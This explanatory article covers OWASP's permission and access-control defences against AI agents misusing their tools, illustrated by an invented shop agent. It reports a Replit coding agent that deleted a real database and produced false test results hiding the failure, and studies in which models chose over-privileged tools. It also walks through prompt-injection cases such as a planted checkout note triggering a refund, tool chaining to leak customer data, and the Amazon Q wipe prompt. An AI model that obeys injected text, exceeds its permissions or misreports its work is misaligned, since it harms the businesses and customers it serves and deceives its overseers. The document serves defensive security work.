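# OWASP's permission and access-control defences against tool misuse by AI agents

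## What OWASP means by tool misuse and what it recommends

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for its "Top 10" lists of the most serious risks in particular kinds of software. Its GenAI Security Project, an open community that OWASP (2026) says has more than 30,000 members, publishes guidance for systems that use large language models. Since 2025, much of the project's work has concerned AI agents. One of the main risks on its lists is tool misuse, in which an agent does harm with a tool it is authorised to use. OWASP mostly recommends controls that engineers already apply to other software, such as narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and checks on each action. It also recommends human approval for actions that could do serious damage.

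An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which steps to take and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function, service or command the agent can call, such as a database query or an email sender. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding program executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, which the model reads before choosing the next step. OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) lists planning and memory as the other usual elements of an agent. Memory can last across sessions, so a bad instruction can remain after the conversation in which it arrived has ended.

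### How a harmful tool call comes about

An invented example, in which all figures are illustrative, will make this concrete. An online shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools:

- `read_order` takes an order number and returns the items, the price and any notes that the customer left.
- `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and pays the money back. The shop has set a ceiling of $500 per refund.
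- `send_email` takes an address and a text, and sends the message.

On an ordinary day a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the order, refunds $40 and emails a confirmation.

Now suppose a dishonest customer poses as staff in the checkout notes field and writes that the order is due a $400 refund. `read_order` returns the note with the rest of the order. The model mistakes the note for an instruction and calls `issue_refund` with $400. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text in an agent's input as an instruction. OWASP traces the weakness to "the lack of separation between data and instructions" in AI agents. The model receives the customer's note and the shop's rules as text in the same input, and nothing reliably marks the rules as instructions and the note as data.

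An agent can make the same call without an attacker. It might misplace a decimal point, or refund one order twice because the customer wrote twice. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) counts both attacks and accidental harm from misaligned agent actions among the risks of agents that organisations deploy for benign purposes. OWASP recounts an accidental case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP attributes this partly to poor separation between test and production systems and to tools that ran without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach.

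A payment system receives the same request whether an attacker planted a $400 refund or the model made it by mistake. A control at the point of the tool call therefore has some chance of stopping either refund, whereas a filter that looks for malicious text can only help against the attacker. OWASP relies heavily on this reasoning. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

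### Tool misuse, privilege compromise and the confused deputy

*Threats and Mitigations* numbers its threats from T1 to T17, and tool misuse is T2. OWASP defines it as attackers manipulating AI agents, through deceptive prompts or commands, into abusing their integrated tools while "operating within authorized permissions". An ordinary access check doesn't catch this, because it only establishes whether a program may perform a given action. The shop's agent may issue refunds of up to $500, so an attacker who tricks it into refunding $400 passes the check without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

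Sequences of calls increase the risk. In one of OWASP's T2 scenarios, an attacker steers a customer-service agent into extracting high-value customers' records and sending them out through an automated email system. The shop's agent could do much the same with `read_order` and `send_email`. In this kind of misuse, called tool chaining, the agent has permission for each step, but nobody gave it permission to mail customer data to a stranger. Other T2 scenarios need only one call with a bad argument, such as one in which a booking agent reserves 500 seats instead of one.

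Privilege compromise, T3, differs in that the attacker exploits a weakness in how the organisation manages permissions, and the agent does things it was never meant to be able to do. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker persuades an agent to invoke temporary administrator rights for "troubleshooting", then uses a misconfiguration to keep them. In the shop, an agent with such rights might raise its own refund ceiling from $500 to $5,000 (illustrative figures, like the rest). Repairing the permission system fixes T3 but not T2, which can occur even when that system works as designed.

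The line between the numbered categories is less firm than it looks, because the organisation chooses what to authorise. If the shop had capped each refund at the price of the order, the $400 call would have exceeded the agent's permissions and failed. Much of OWASP's advice on tool misuse amounts to narrowing an agent's permissions so that they allow fewer harmful actions.

Whether an action is authorised also depends on whose permissions are checked. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with less authority tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. The shop's agent has permission to issue refunds and the customer does not, but the customer can use the agent's permission by writing a note. OWASP recommends narrowing what an agent may do when it acts for a user, and also checking whether the user who submits a prompt has authority for the action that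 follows. In the shop, the second check would have to establish whether the customer is owed the money, which is harder to verify than whether the agent holds a valid key.

### The documents

OWASP's guidance is spread over several publications. *Threats and Mitigations*, now at version 1.1 (December 2025), catalogues the threats and provides six "playbooks" of countermeasures. Playbook 3 covers tool misuse along with privilege compromise, attacks through generated code, resource overload and supply-chain attacks. Its preventive measures include strict limits on which tools an agent can execute, sandboxes, rate limits and access that expires immediately after use. For monitoring and response, OWASP recommends logging every tool interaction, detecting command chains that get around security policies, and requiring "explicit user approval" for financial, medical or administrative functions.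 A refund is a financial function, but the "user", taken literally, is the customer asking for it, so the shop would need its staff to approve refunds instead.

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* appeared in the same month. It condenses the material into ten risks, the second of which is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" (ASI02). OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with input. An expert board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result. The list also introduced the term "least agency". Least privilege, an old security rule, means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Least agency extends this rule to autonomy. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes it as giving agents the minimum autonomy required for safe, bounded tasks.

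ASI02 is broader than T2. The T2 definition covers only misuse by attackers, while TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege and poisoned inputs as causes of ASI02. An error that involves no attacker therefore falls under ASI02 but, strictly, not under T2.

The categories also overlap in practice. To illustrate ASI02, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites an incident involving Amazon Q, a coding agent. An attacker slipped a prompt into its public code repository that told the agent to wipe the user's system, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it in an update. *Threats and Mitigations* lists the same incident under supply-chain attacks, and OWASP notes there that the prompt failed to execute as intended. Both labels are defensible, since the supply-chain label describes how the instruction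 got in and the tool-misuse label describes what it was meant to do with the agent's tools. But the incident is an odd example of tool misuse, because the tools did not do what the attacker wanted. It is also a reason not to read too much into counts of incidents by category.

Such counts now feed into OWASP's rankings. The third publication, the 2026 edition of the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, was released in August 2026 and covers language-model software in general. Its nearest equivalent to tool misuse is Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as a vulnerability that allows unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output to lead to damaging actions, with three main causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The shop's agent would have too much functionality if it also had an unneeded tool for deleting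 orders. A $500 ceiling in a shop where most orders cost under $100 would give it too many permissions, and letting it pay out without asking anyone would give it too much autonomy.

The ranking rests mostly on expert opinion. Cyber Security News reports that the project gave roughly 75% of the weight to a vote among practitioners and 25% to incident data. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. With those weights, the vote can easily override the incident data, as it did for prompt injection, which practitioners ranked first even though it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard and so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the counts could also be low because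 defenders overrate the threat.

In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, calls Excessive Agency the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record "agree most clearly". But a count of public reports does not show how likely any particular agent is to misuse a tool, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident.

### The eight guidelines for ASI02

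For tool misuse specifically, OWASP gives eight guidelines. The developer Will Velida, in *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, quotes each of them while applying them to an agent of his own. In plain words they ask for the following:

| Guideline | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least agency and least privilege | Give each tool only the permissions, data, call rate and network destinations that its task needs. |
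| Action-level authentication and approval | Authenticate every tool call, and have a person confirm high-impact actions after seeing a preview. |
| Execution sandboxes and egress controls | Run tools and code in isolation, and block all network destinations that are not on an approved list. |
| Policy enforcement ("intent gate") | Treat the model's output as untrusted, and check each call's intent and arguments before it runs. |
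| Adaptive tool budgeting | Cap cost, call rate or tokens, and slow or cut off an agent that passes the cap. |
| Just-in-time and ephemeral access | Issue temporary credentials that expire right after use and work only for one user's session. |
| Semantic and identity validation | Fix the exact name and version of each tool, check what a call means as well as its form, and refuse if in doubt. |
| Logging, monitoring and drift detection | Keep unalterable logs of all calls, and watch for odd rates or sequences, such as a database read followed by an external transfer. |

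Several of these defences would not stop the single $400 refund, because the call is authenticated, goes to an approved destination, uses a fresh credential and takes up very little of a budget. A tighter permission, a check on the arguments or a person who looks at the order could stop it. Budgets and monitoring are more useful when the attacker tries the trick a hundred times.

These recommendations are voluntary. OWASP issues *Threats and Mitigations* for "general informational purposes only", and the guidelines are a list of controls, not a product that somebody has built and tested as a whole. They also contain no numbers. For example, OWASP recommends a maximum call rate for each tool but leaves the developer to set it.

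Velida's small project is an agent that answers questions about its owner's health data through 12 read-only tools. Velida counts five guidelines as fully implemented and three as partial. The agent still lacked a central policy check, a limit on tool calls per session and full logging of arguments. That seems reasonable for a read-only hobby project, but Velida adds that these controls become critical for agents that can write to databases or send email, and the shop's agent also moves money. One developer's account of one agent is thin evidence, but it suggests that people put off the controls that agents with more dangerous tools need most.

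Agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) recommended controls similar to OWASP's in guidance from May 2026.

### From a list of controls to working software

Two additions from the second half of 2026 concern how to put the advice into practice. One is the Agent Control Standard, a technical specification that Zenity developed and launched in May 2026 before donating it to OWASP, according to Forkast. The launch release on Business Wire presents it as the implementation layer that other frameworks leave unspecified. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it defines how agent platforms expose "middleware hooks", points in an agent's run where outside code can step in, and how an organisation can use them to enforce safety policies. The policies are meant to be portable, so the shop could write down once that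 no refund may exceed the price of the order, and keep the rule if it later moved its agent to another framework.

The standard is young. Pillar Security, a founding contributor, gives the version as 0.1.0 in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*. The hooks determine only where a check can run. Someone at the shop still has to decide what the refund rule should be, and a bad rule will be enforced as reliably as a good one.

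OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (November 2026) is a guide for people who build and defend agents. It treats access controls and runtime protection as part of an application's full life cycle, from choosing an architecture to assurance testing, and covers both single-agent and multi-agent systems.

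## Limiting which tools an agent can use, and with what credentials

Least privilege is decades older than AI agents. For most software, a developer can apply it once, before release, because the program does a fixed set of things. An agent chooses its own steps while it runs, so its developer has to set limits at several levels, and some of those limits have to change during a conversation.

### Where least privilege applies

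The outermost limit is on which tools the model can see. An agent's program lists the available tools in the model's input, and the model picks from the list. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, treat a tool's presence on that list as temporary authority. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise an email. If the email comes from an attacker and the list includes tools for sending, forwarding and deleting, the only defence is the model's willingness to refuse the attacker's instructions.

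An agent can see a tool before it is allowed to call it. The shop's agent could see `issue_refund`, so it could tell a customer that refunds exist, but the surrounding program would block the call until the customer had filed a complaint about an order.

Access to the data behind each tool needs to be limited separately. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes a finance executive who wants an agent to check the day's meetings. The developer has correctly limited the agent to a calendar tool, but the tool logs in with the executive's full Google token, which gives access to far more than the calendar. Similarly, a `read_order` tool that holds the shop's master database key can reach every customer's orders.

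Agents can also hand work to other agents. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace authority from the user through the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tools. In a well-formed system, authority never grows at a hand-over. If the shop's agent asks a sub-agent to summarise a customer's past orders, the sub-agent needs only `read_order` for that customer. If it had a copy of the main agent's credentials, a note in an old order could lead it to pay a refund. OWASP recommends blocking the transfer of privileges between agents except in predefined workflows. In one of its scenarios, an attacker bounces a request between agents until the system treats it as already validated by another agent and grants it elevated access.

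Least agency limits how much an agent may do on its own, whereas the limits above restrict what it can reach. Zenity describes least agency as governing which autonomous actions an agent may take, in what sequence, under what conditions and with what oversight. If two versions of the shop's agent have identical permissions, but one pays a refund as soon as the model writes the call and the other waits for a member of staff to agree, the first has more agency. Some rules could count as limits on either privilege or agency, such as a rule that the agent must read an order before refunding it.

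### Allowlists, scoped credentials and just-in-time access

The simplest way to limit an agent's tools is an allowlist, a list of permitted tools with all others refused. It is only as precise as the tools on it. Some browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, see no sense in writing policies at that level, since the same click can open a page or delete an account. They point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies policies to the messages the browser sends to websites, where it is clear what an action does.

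A scoped credential is a key or token that is valid only for stated actions, data and time. Just-in-time access means that the agent receives the credential when it needs it and loses it straight afterwards. In the shop, with illustrative figures, a refund might go as follows:

1. The customer signs in and files a complaint about a broken $40 kettle. The shop's website records who the customer is and which order the complaint concerns.
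2. The model writes a call to `issue_refund` for that order.
3. The surrounding program holds the call and asks a credential service for a token. It identifies itself as the customer-service agent and does not borrow an employee's login.
4. The service checks that `issue_refund` is on the agent's allowlist, that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, that a complaint exists and that nobody has refunded the order already.
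5. The service issues a token for one refund on that order, of at most $40, within five minutes.
6. The program attaches the token to the call. The payment system checks it and pays. The model never sees the token, so injected text cannot trick it into revealing one.
7. The token expires on use, or after five minutes if the payment fails.

NHIMG, which publishes a journal on the identities of software and AI agents, recommends much the same design. The agent authenticates as a program instead of a person, and for each task it receives a credential that allows as few actions as possible and expires automatically. A separate identity also helps investigators work out who caused an action. TechRepublic notes that this is hard when agents inherit human or system credentials, as many do.

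The shop's full permission profile could look like this (all limits are illustrative):

| Tool | When the agent may call it | What the credential covers | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | Once the customer has signed in | That customer's orders | At the end of the conversation |
| `issue_refund` | Once the customer has filed a complaint | The order in the complaint, up to the price paid minus earlier refunds | After one use or five minutes |
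| `send_email` | Once the agent has read an order | The address on the customer's account | After two messages, or at the end of the conversation |
| Any other tool | Never | Nothing | Not applicable |

Some credential systems cannot express a limit such as "the price paid". If the shop uses one of these, it needs a separate check on the arguments of the call.

Short token lifetimes mainly protect against theft. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage and impersonates the agent across a company's systems until someone revokes the token. A five-minute token would probably have expired before the attacker found it. Short lifetimes do much less when an attacker has fooled the agent, because the agent will request a fresh token for the harmful call. The check in step 4 helps in that case, but only because it relies on facts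 that the attacker cannot write into a checkout note.

### The objection that misuse stays within permissions

OWASP's own definition of tool misuse seems to make all this beside the point. The objection runs:

- Tool misuse happens within the permissions an agent has.
- Access control refuses only what nobody has granted.
- Therefore access control cannot stop tool misuse.

The conclusion holds for any fixed set of permissions, but narrowing the permissions turns some misuse into refused calls. For example, capping refunds at the order's price blocks the $400 refund on a $40 kettle. Under the profile above, an injected instruction to email other customers' orders to a stranger also fails, because `read_order` returns only one customer's orders and `send_email` reaches only that customer's address. The refund cap protects the shop's money, although a purist could say that access control has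 only reclassified the misuse, not stopped it.

Limiting an agent's tools and credentials does not stop it from misusing permissions that its task needs. An agent that can refund $40 for a broken kettle can also refund $40 for an intact one. If a customer bought a $400 coffee machine and filed a complaint, a planted note could get the agent to refund $400 without exceeding any limit in its profile. No credential can be made valid only if the machine is broken, because neither the credential service nor the payment system has that information. Iyer and Babu concede that their own method has the same gap, since it does not prevent misuse of a high-risk tool after legitimate authorisation. A narrow profile therefore prevents most of the harm that an order-tracking agent could do, but much less of the harm that a claims-paying agent could do.

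### Why the limit must sit outside the model

A developer could instead write the limits into the model's instructions, telling it to refund only the signed-in customer's orders. This is easy and often works, but an attacker can keep trying until it fails. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time, so an attacker can exploit the other 1%. They add that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.

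*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares instructing an agent to respect its tool permissions with enforcing them outside the agent. The experiment used 507 tools in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. Uppala wrote 200 adversarial tasks in which the most relevant tool was one the agent was not authorised to use. In one, an analytics agent receives a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer and demanding an urgent $5,000 refund. Other tasks named the forbidden operation outright, only implied it, or led up to it with a harmless request.

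Three models each attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model saw all the tools and received no guidance. In the second, it saw all the tools, with a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest. In the third, it saw only the permitted tools, because a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) had removed the others. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorised tool.

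| Model | No guidance | Prompt with allowlist | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The "no guidance" rates come from models that had not been told to avoid the tools, although Uppala's abstract attributes them to models that had been told so explicitly. They are therefore less alarming than they look. The relevant rates are those for models given the instruction, and these vary widely. The 37% rate comes from one small model.

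The design probably inflates the prompted rates too, because the models had to pick a tool. When Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, with only the prompt to guide them, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases and Llama in 13%. Some of Haiku's 11.5% may therefore come from having to pick a tool. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, and Uppala tried only one prompt template. The exact percentages will not carry over to other systems, but it would be rash to expect a prompt to reduce them to zero.

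The proxy's 0% follows from its design, so testing more tasks would not have made the result more convincing. The proxy reads a token that states the agent's role, looks up which categories of tool the role permits, and returns only those tools. It checks again when a call arrives, so it also refuses a tool name that the model invented or copied from injected text. The added delay was small, with a median of about 1.5 milliseconds per tool listing on a single test machine.

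Uppala states that this guarantee assumes a trustworthy issuer of role tokens and a tool registry that nobody has tampered with. The proxy does not cover a hand-over to another agent with broader permissions. The tools must also be labelled correctly. The analytics agent in the example did not need to pay refunds, but the shop's agent does, so a proxy of this kind would leave `issue_refund` on that agent's list when the false executive wrote in.

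### When a narrower tool would do

An agent may also pick a broader tool than it needs when several permitted tools can do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this in 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task, three narrow tools with lower privileges and three broad tools with higher ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone. The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, to see whether the agent would retry, try another narrow tool or use a broad one. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool within five turns while a narrow one remained untried.

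Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B reached 64.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 55.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but it turned to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Some of this is hard to blame on the model, because after two tools have failed it is reasonable to guess that the third will too, and many people would do the same. But the broad tool exposes just as much data even when the guess is reasonable.

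Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their use of over-privileged tools. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on a separate safety test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Training models specifically to avoid over-privileged tools worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to about 27% with little loss of general ability. This is a useful improvement, but 27% is still far too high for training to serve as an access control.

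A proxy that checks roles would not have prevented any of these choices, since the agents had permission to use all six tools. The remedy is not to grant the broad tools. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, agents could have done without them when the tools were working, because the narrow ones were always sufficient. During an outage, agents without the broad tools would have had to wait or would have failed, and developers often grant broad access to avoid that.

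### Who writes the policy

The shop can write its profile in advance because its agent does only a few things. A general assistant is harder to confine because its task depends on what the user asks. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast it with a phone app, whose developer knows what the app is for and can request suitable permissions at installation. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a platform for software projects, saying that the work is done. The right policy, which nobody could have written before the request, lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session.

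The user may then ask for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. By now the agent has read the issue page, which may contain an attacker's text. Starting afresh and predicting a new policy from the request alone is secure, but the agent loses the context of its earlier work. Keeping that context could let the attacker's text influence the new permissions. The researchers treat this as an open problem and call for policy languages that allow formal reasoning about how each new permission changes an agent's overall privileges.

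A policy that is too tight blocks legitimate requests. The shop's profile would block the agent from sending a receipt to a customer's new email address, or from discussing an order with the person who received it as a gift. Each false refusal creates work for staff or loses a customer, and after enough of them someone will be tempted to widen the permissions. Uppala's test on 140 legitimate requests shows that the effect on useful work is hard to predict. The proxy never denied an authorised call, yet compared with the prompt alone it raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Uppala attributes the differences to the change in the list of tools the models chose from.

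Researchers have begun to build systems that restrict tools automatically. Yang and colleagues cite several, including AgenTRIM and MiniScope. Iyer and Babu propose another, risk-aware causal gating, which works out from the goal which tools the agent needs next. Each tool has a description that states what information it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which facts must hold before anyone may use it. The system searches for a sequence of tools that leads to the goal and gives each sequence a score, where lower is better:

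score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A harmless tool has a risk of 0, a moderately risky one 1 and a high-risk one, such as a payment, 4. The operator sets λ (lambda) according to how much risk is acceptable. At the default of 2, one step with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the system would choose up to eight harmless steps to the same goal instead. It then shows the model only the next tool or tools in the chosen sequence, and hides any risky one until a trusted source has established the required facts. In the shop, `issue_refund` would stay hidden until the website had recorded a complaint. If no trusted step can supply a missing fact, the system requests human intervention.

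Iyer and Babu tested the method on 80 tasks in which a risky tool was tempting but not yet authorised, with three injected instructions for each. They used seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier. The models made the tool call the attacker wanted in 25% of trials when the system chose tools only by need, and in none with the risk gate. All seven completed every task that legitimately required a risky tool. The gate raised token use by about 17%.

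The identical 25% for seven very different models equals the share of trials in which the simpler filter exposed the dangerous tool, so it reflects the filter and reveals little about how easily each model is fooled. The setting of λ also matters a great deal. In a separate test with a scripted agent, half of the tasks that required authorisation failed when λ was 0.5, because the system kept choosing a short, risky route that its own gate then blocked. When λ was 2, none failed for that reason.

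The protection fails if an attacker can forge the facts used to grant access. In the benchmark, reading an email can count as confirming the recipient of the reply. Iyer and Babu specify that the confirmation comes from verified metadata, not the message text, but a careless developer could easily confuse the two. In the shop, the equivalent mistake would be to accept a checkout note as proof of a complaint.

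The method also solves only part of the policy-writing problem. People still have to write and label the tool descriptions, and the benchmark supplies each task's goal in a form the system can use, such as "email sent". A real customer might write "please sort out my order", which has to be interpreted as a request for a refund, a replacement or an apology before the system can work out which tools to allow. If a language model makes that decision after reading the order notes, an attacker can try to influence it through those notes.

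## Checking each tool call and containing the damage

A developer can set an agent's permissions in advance, but the model fills in the arguments of each call as it works, so a permitted call can still contain the wrong amount or address. OWASP therefore recommends a policy enforcement point, code outside the model that checks each call before it runs. Such checks miss some bad calls, so OWASP also recommends limits on how much harm a call can do.

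### One call through the enforcement point

In the running example, a planted note leads the model to propose a $400 refund for a $40 kettle (all the shop's figures are again illustrative). The shop's enforcement point could handle the call like this:

1. The code holds the call, so nothing the model has written takes effect yet.
2. It checks that `issue_refund` is on the agent's allowlist.
3. It checks the type of each argument. The order number must have the right format, and the amount must be a number.
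4. It checks ranges. The amount must be above zero and no higher than the price paid minus earlier refunds. The $400 call fails here, while a $40 call would go on to the next check.
5. It checks origin. The order number must match the complaint that the customer filed on the website.
6. It allows the call, refuses it or escalates it to a member of staff.

After a refusal, the model receives an error message and can try something else. If the check breaks, for example because the order database is down, a safe design "fails closed", meaning it refuses the call. A specification that Microsoft describes allows four verdicts on a call (allow, warn, deny or escalate) and covers what happens when the checking process fails.

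An enforcement point can change a call or its result as well as block it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a system that sits between an agent and its tools. It permits, denies or defers each call, and denies a deferred call if nobody decides in time. It can also narrow a database query before it runs and remove fields from the answer before the model sees them. The shop could use this to strip the checkout notes from every order, so that the attacker's text never reached the model. The agent could not then answer questions about delivery instructions that honest customers had left in those notes.

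The reasons for not relying on a model to enforce limits also apply to a second model that reviews the first one's calls. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the check must therefore be conventional code, since whether a transfer exceeds a dollar limit has a definite answer. This argument is persuasive for amounts and addresses, but less helpful for questions that code cannot settle, such as whether the customer wanted a refund or a replacement.

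### Valid calls with the wrong meaning

OWASP's scenario of a booking agent that reserves 500 seats instead of one shows the limits of simple checks. Syntactic validation checks only the form of a call, including whether each value has the right type and falls within the permitted range. If the airline capped each booking at nine seats (a detail added here to OWASP's scenario), this check would reject the order for 500. But it would accept an order for nine seats instead of one, because nine is within the cap.

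Catching that error requires semantic validation, which compares what the call would do with what the customer wanted. The code needs a trustworthy record of the customer's wishes, such as the number typed into a booking form or the number of passengers named. If the only record is a chat, a program has to interpret it, probably a language model, which can misread the chat or follow an injected instruction.

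Range checks are still worth having because they are easy to add and stop the largest errors. In Velida's health-data agent, one tool refuses any request for more than 365 days of data, which limits how much an attacker can make it fetch in one request. The tool's description states the limit, and its code enforces it in case the model requests more anyway. Another tool silently reduces any request for more than 50 records to 50. That is reasonable for reading data but would be a poor way to handle refunds. If the shop's code silently turned a $400 refund into a $40 one, it would pay out on a call that somebody ought to investigate.

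### Rate limits and budgets

A cap on each call does not limit the total. Suppose the shop lowers its ceiling to $50 per refund and allows the agent five refunds an hour. The agent works day and night, so an attacker who controls it could still take:

$50 × 5 refunds × 24 hours = $6,000 a day

The shop therefore also needs a cap on total refunds per day. If the cap is $600, the shop can lose at most $600 a day, however the attacker spreads the calls. The cap has to cover the whole agent and not just one conversation, because otherwise an attacker could open a new conversation whenever the old one reached its limit.

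These limits cap the loss but do not detect intent. Twelve fraudulent refunds of $50 fit within the daily cap, and the budget code treats them the same as twelve honest ones. It will also block honest refunds on a day when a faulty batch of kettles brings in many complaints. An attacker might also use up the budget on purpose. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker floods an agent with requests until it exhausts its quota with an outside service, which locks out legitimate users. Sending further refunds to staff once the cap is reached would be kinder to customers than refusing them, but would give staff more work at the busiest time.

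OWASP also advises flagging an agent that calls the same tool unusually often within a short time. This can reveal an attack, but an attacker who spaces out the calls can avoid being flagged.

### Tool chaining and where arguments come from

Checking calls one at a time does not stop tool chaining, such as using `read_order` and then `send_email` to send a customer's address and purchases to a stranger. In a similar example from OWASP, an attacker's hidden instructions make an office assistant search the user's private data and send the results out in a calendar invitation. Millstone and colleagues note that an agent can do such harm when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. They advise removing or controlling at least one of the three.

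One approach is to forbid dangerous combinations of tools. However, someone has to think of each combination, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from three with three tools to 435 with 30. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested enforcement on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. To simulate a fully compromised model, the researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run. Eighteen attacks succeeded despite enforcement, four of them because the policy did not list the dangerous combination.

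The other main defence against tool chaining is to track where each argument came from. The permission profile in the previous section let `send_email` reach only the address on the customer's account. Suppose the shop also wants the agent to email couriers about lost parcels. The enforcement point could accept an address from the customer's account or the shop's list of couriers, and refuse one that appears only in a checkout note. A second rule could limit the details of an order to that order's customer or courier, and the code could enforce both rules without having to recognise an attack.

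*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, calls a structured record of an agent's run its "execution provenance". It distinguishes information that influenced an action from evidence that supports the action. The planted note influences the shop's refund, but it is not evidence that the shop owes one. The survey found that few systems report protecting these records against tampering.

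*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an origin rule on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its system compiles a written policy into code that checks each call. The origin rule allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or who already appeared in the user's transaction history. For seven of the benchmark's nine attacker goals in banking, whether a call was legitimate depended on whether the user had named the target. The system refused every call that targeted the attacker's account in 288 combinations of task and attack.

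In eight of the 288 cases, the agent still made an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits. The rule also refused a legitimate payment. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number appeared only in that file, where an attacker would put a false one. The code could not tell a real bill from a forged one by the account number's origin alone.

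### Results from tests of enforcement systems

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the question left open in the previous section of how an agent's policy can change during a task without an attacker influencing the change. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request, with rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use. After each tool result, the model may propose a new policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then determines whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If the new policy only narrows the permissions, it takes effect at once, but if it widens them, it needs approval.

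In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. They had the system approve all of these automatically, to imitate a careless user. Attack success still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each change that widened it, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero.

Yu and colleagues later ran Progent themselves on the banking tasks, using a smaller open model, and compared it with NOMOS. The table gives both sets of AgentDojo results. Task success is the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack.

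| Test | Defence | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four AgentDojo domains, GPT-4o | None | 39.9% | 79.4% |
| | Progent | 1.0% | 76.3% |
| Banking only, Gemma 4 26B | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Yu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, and 16 banking tasks are too few to measure task success precisely. But their explanation of Progent's failures is convincing. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient, so a policy derived from the request could not restrict whom the agent paid.

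The starting rates in the table also overstate how vulnerable current models are to these attacks. GPT-4o dates from 2024. In a small test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), no attack succeeded against two 2026 models on 20 banking cases without any defence. The models did make seven tool calls towards the attacker during the tests, which a list of known payees blocked. A benchmark with fixed attacks can show little of what enforcement adds for models this resistant.

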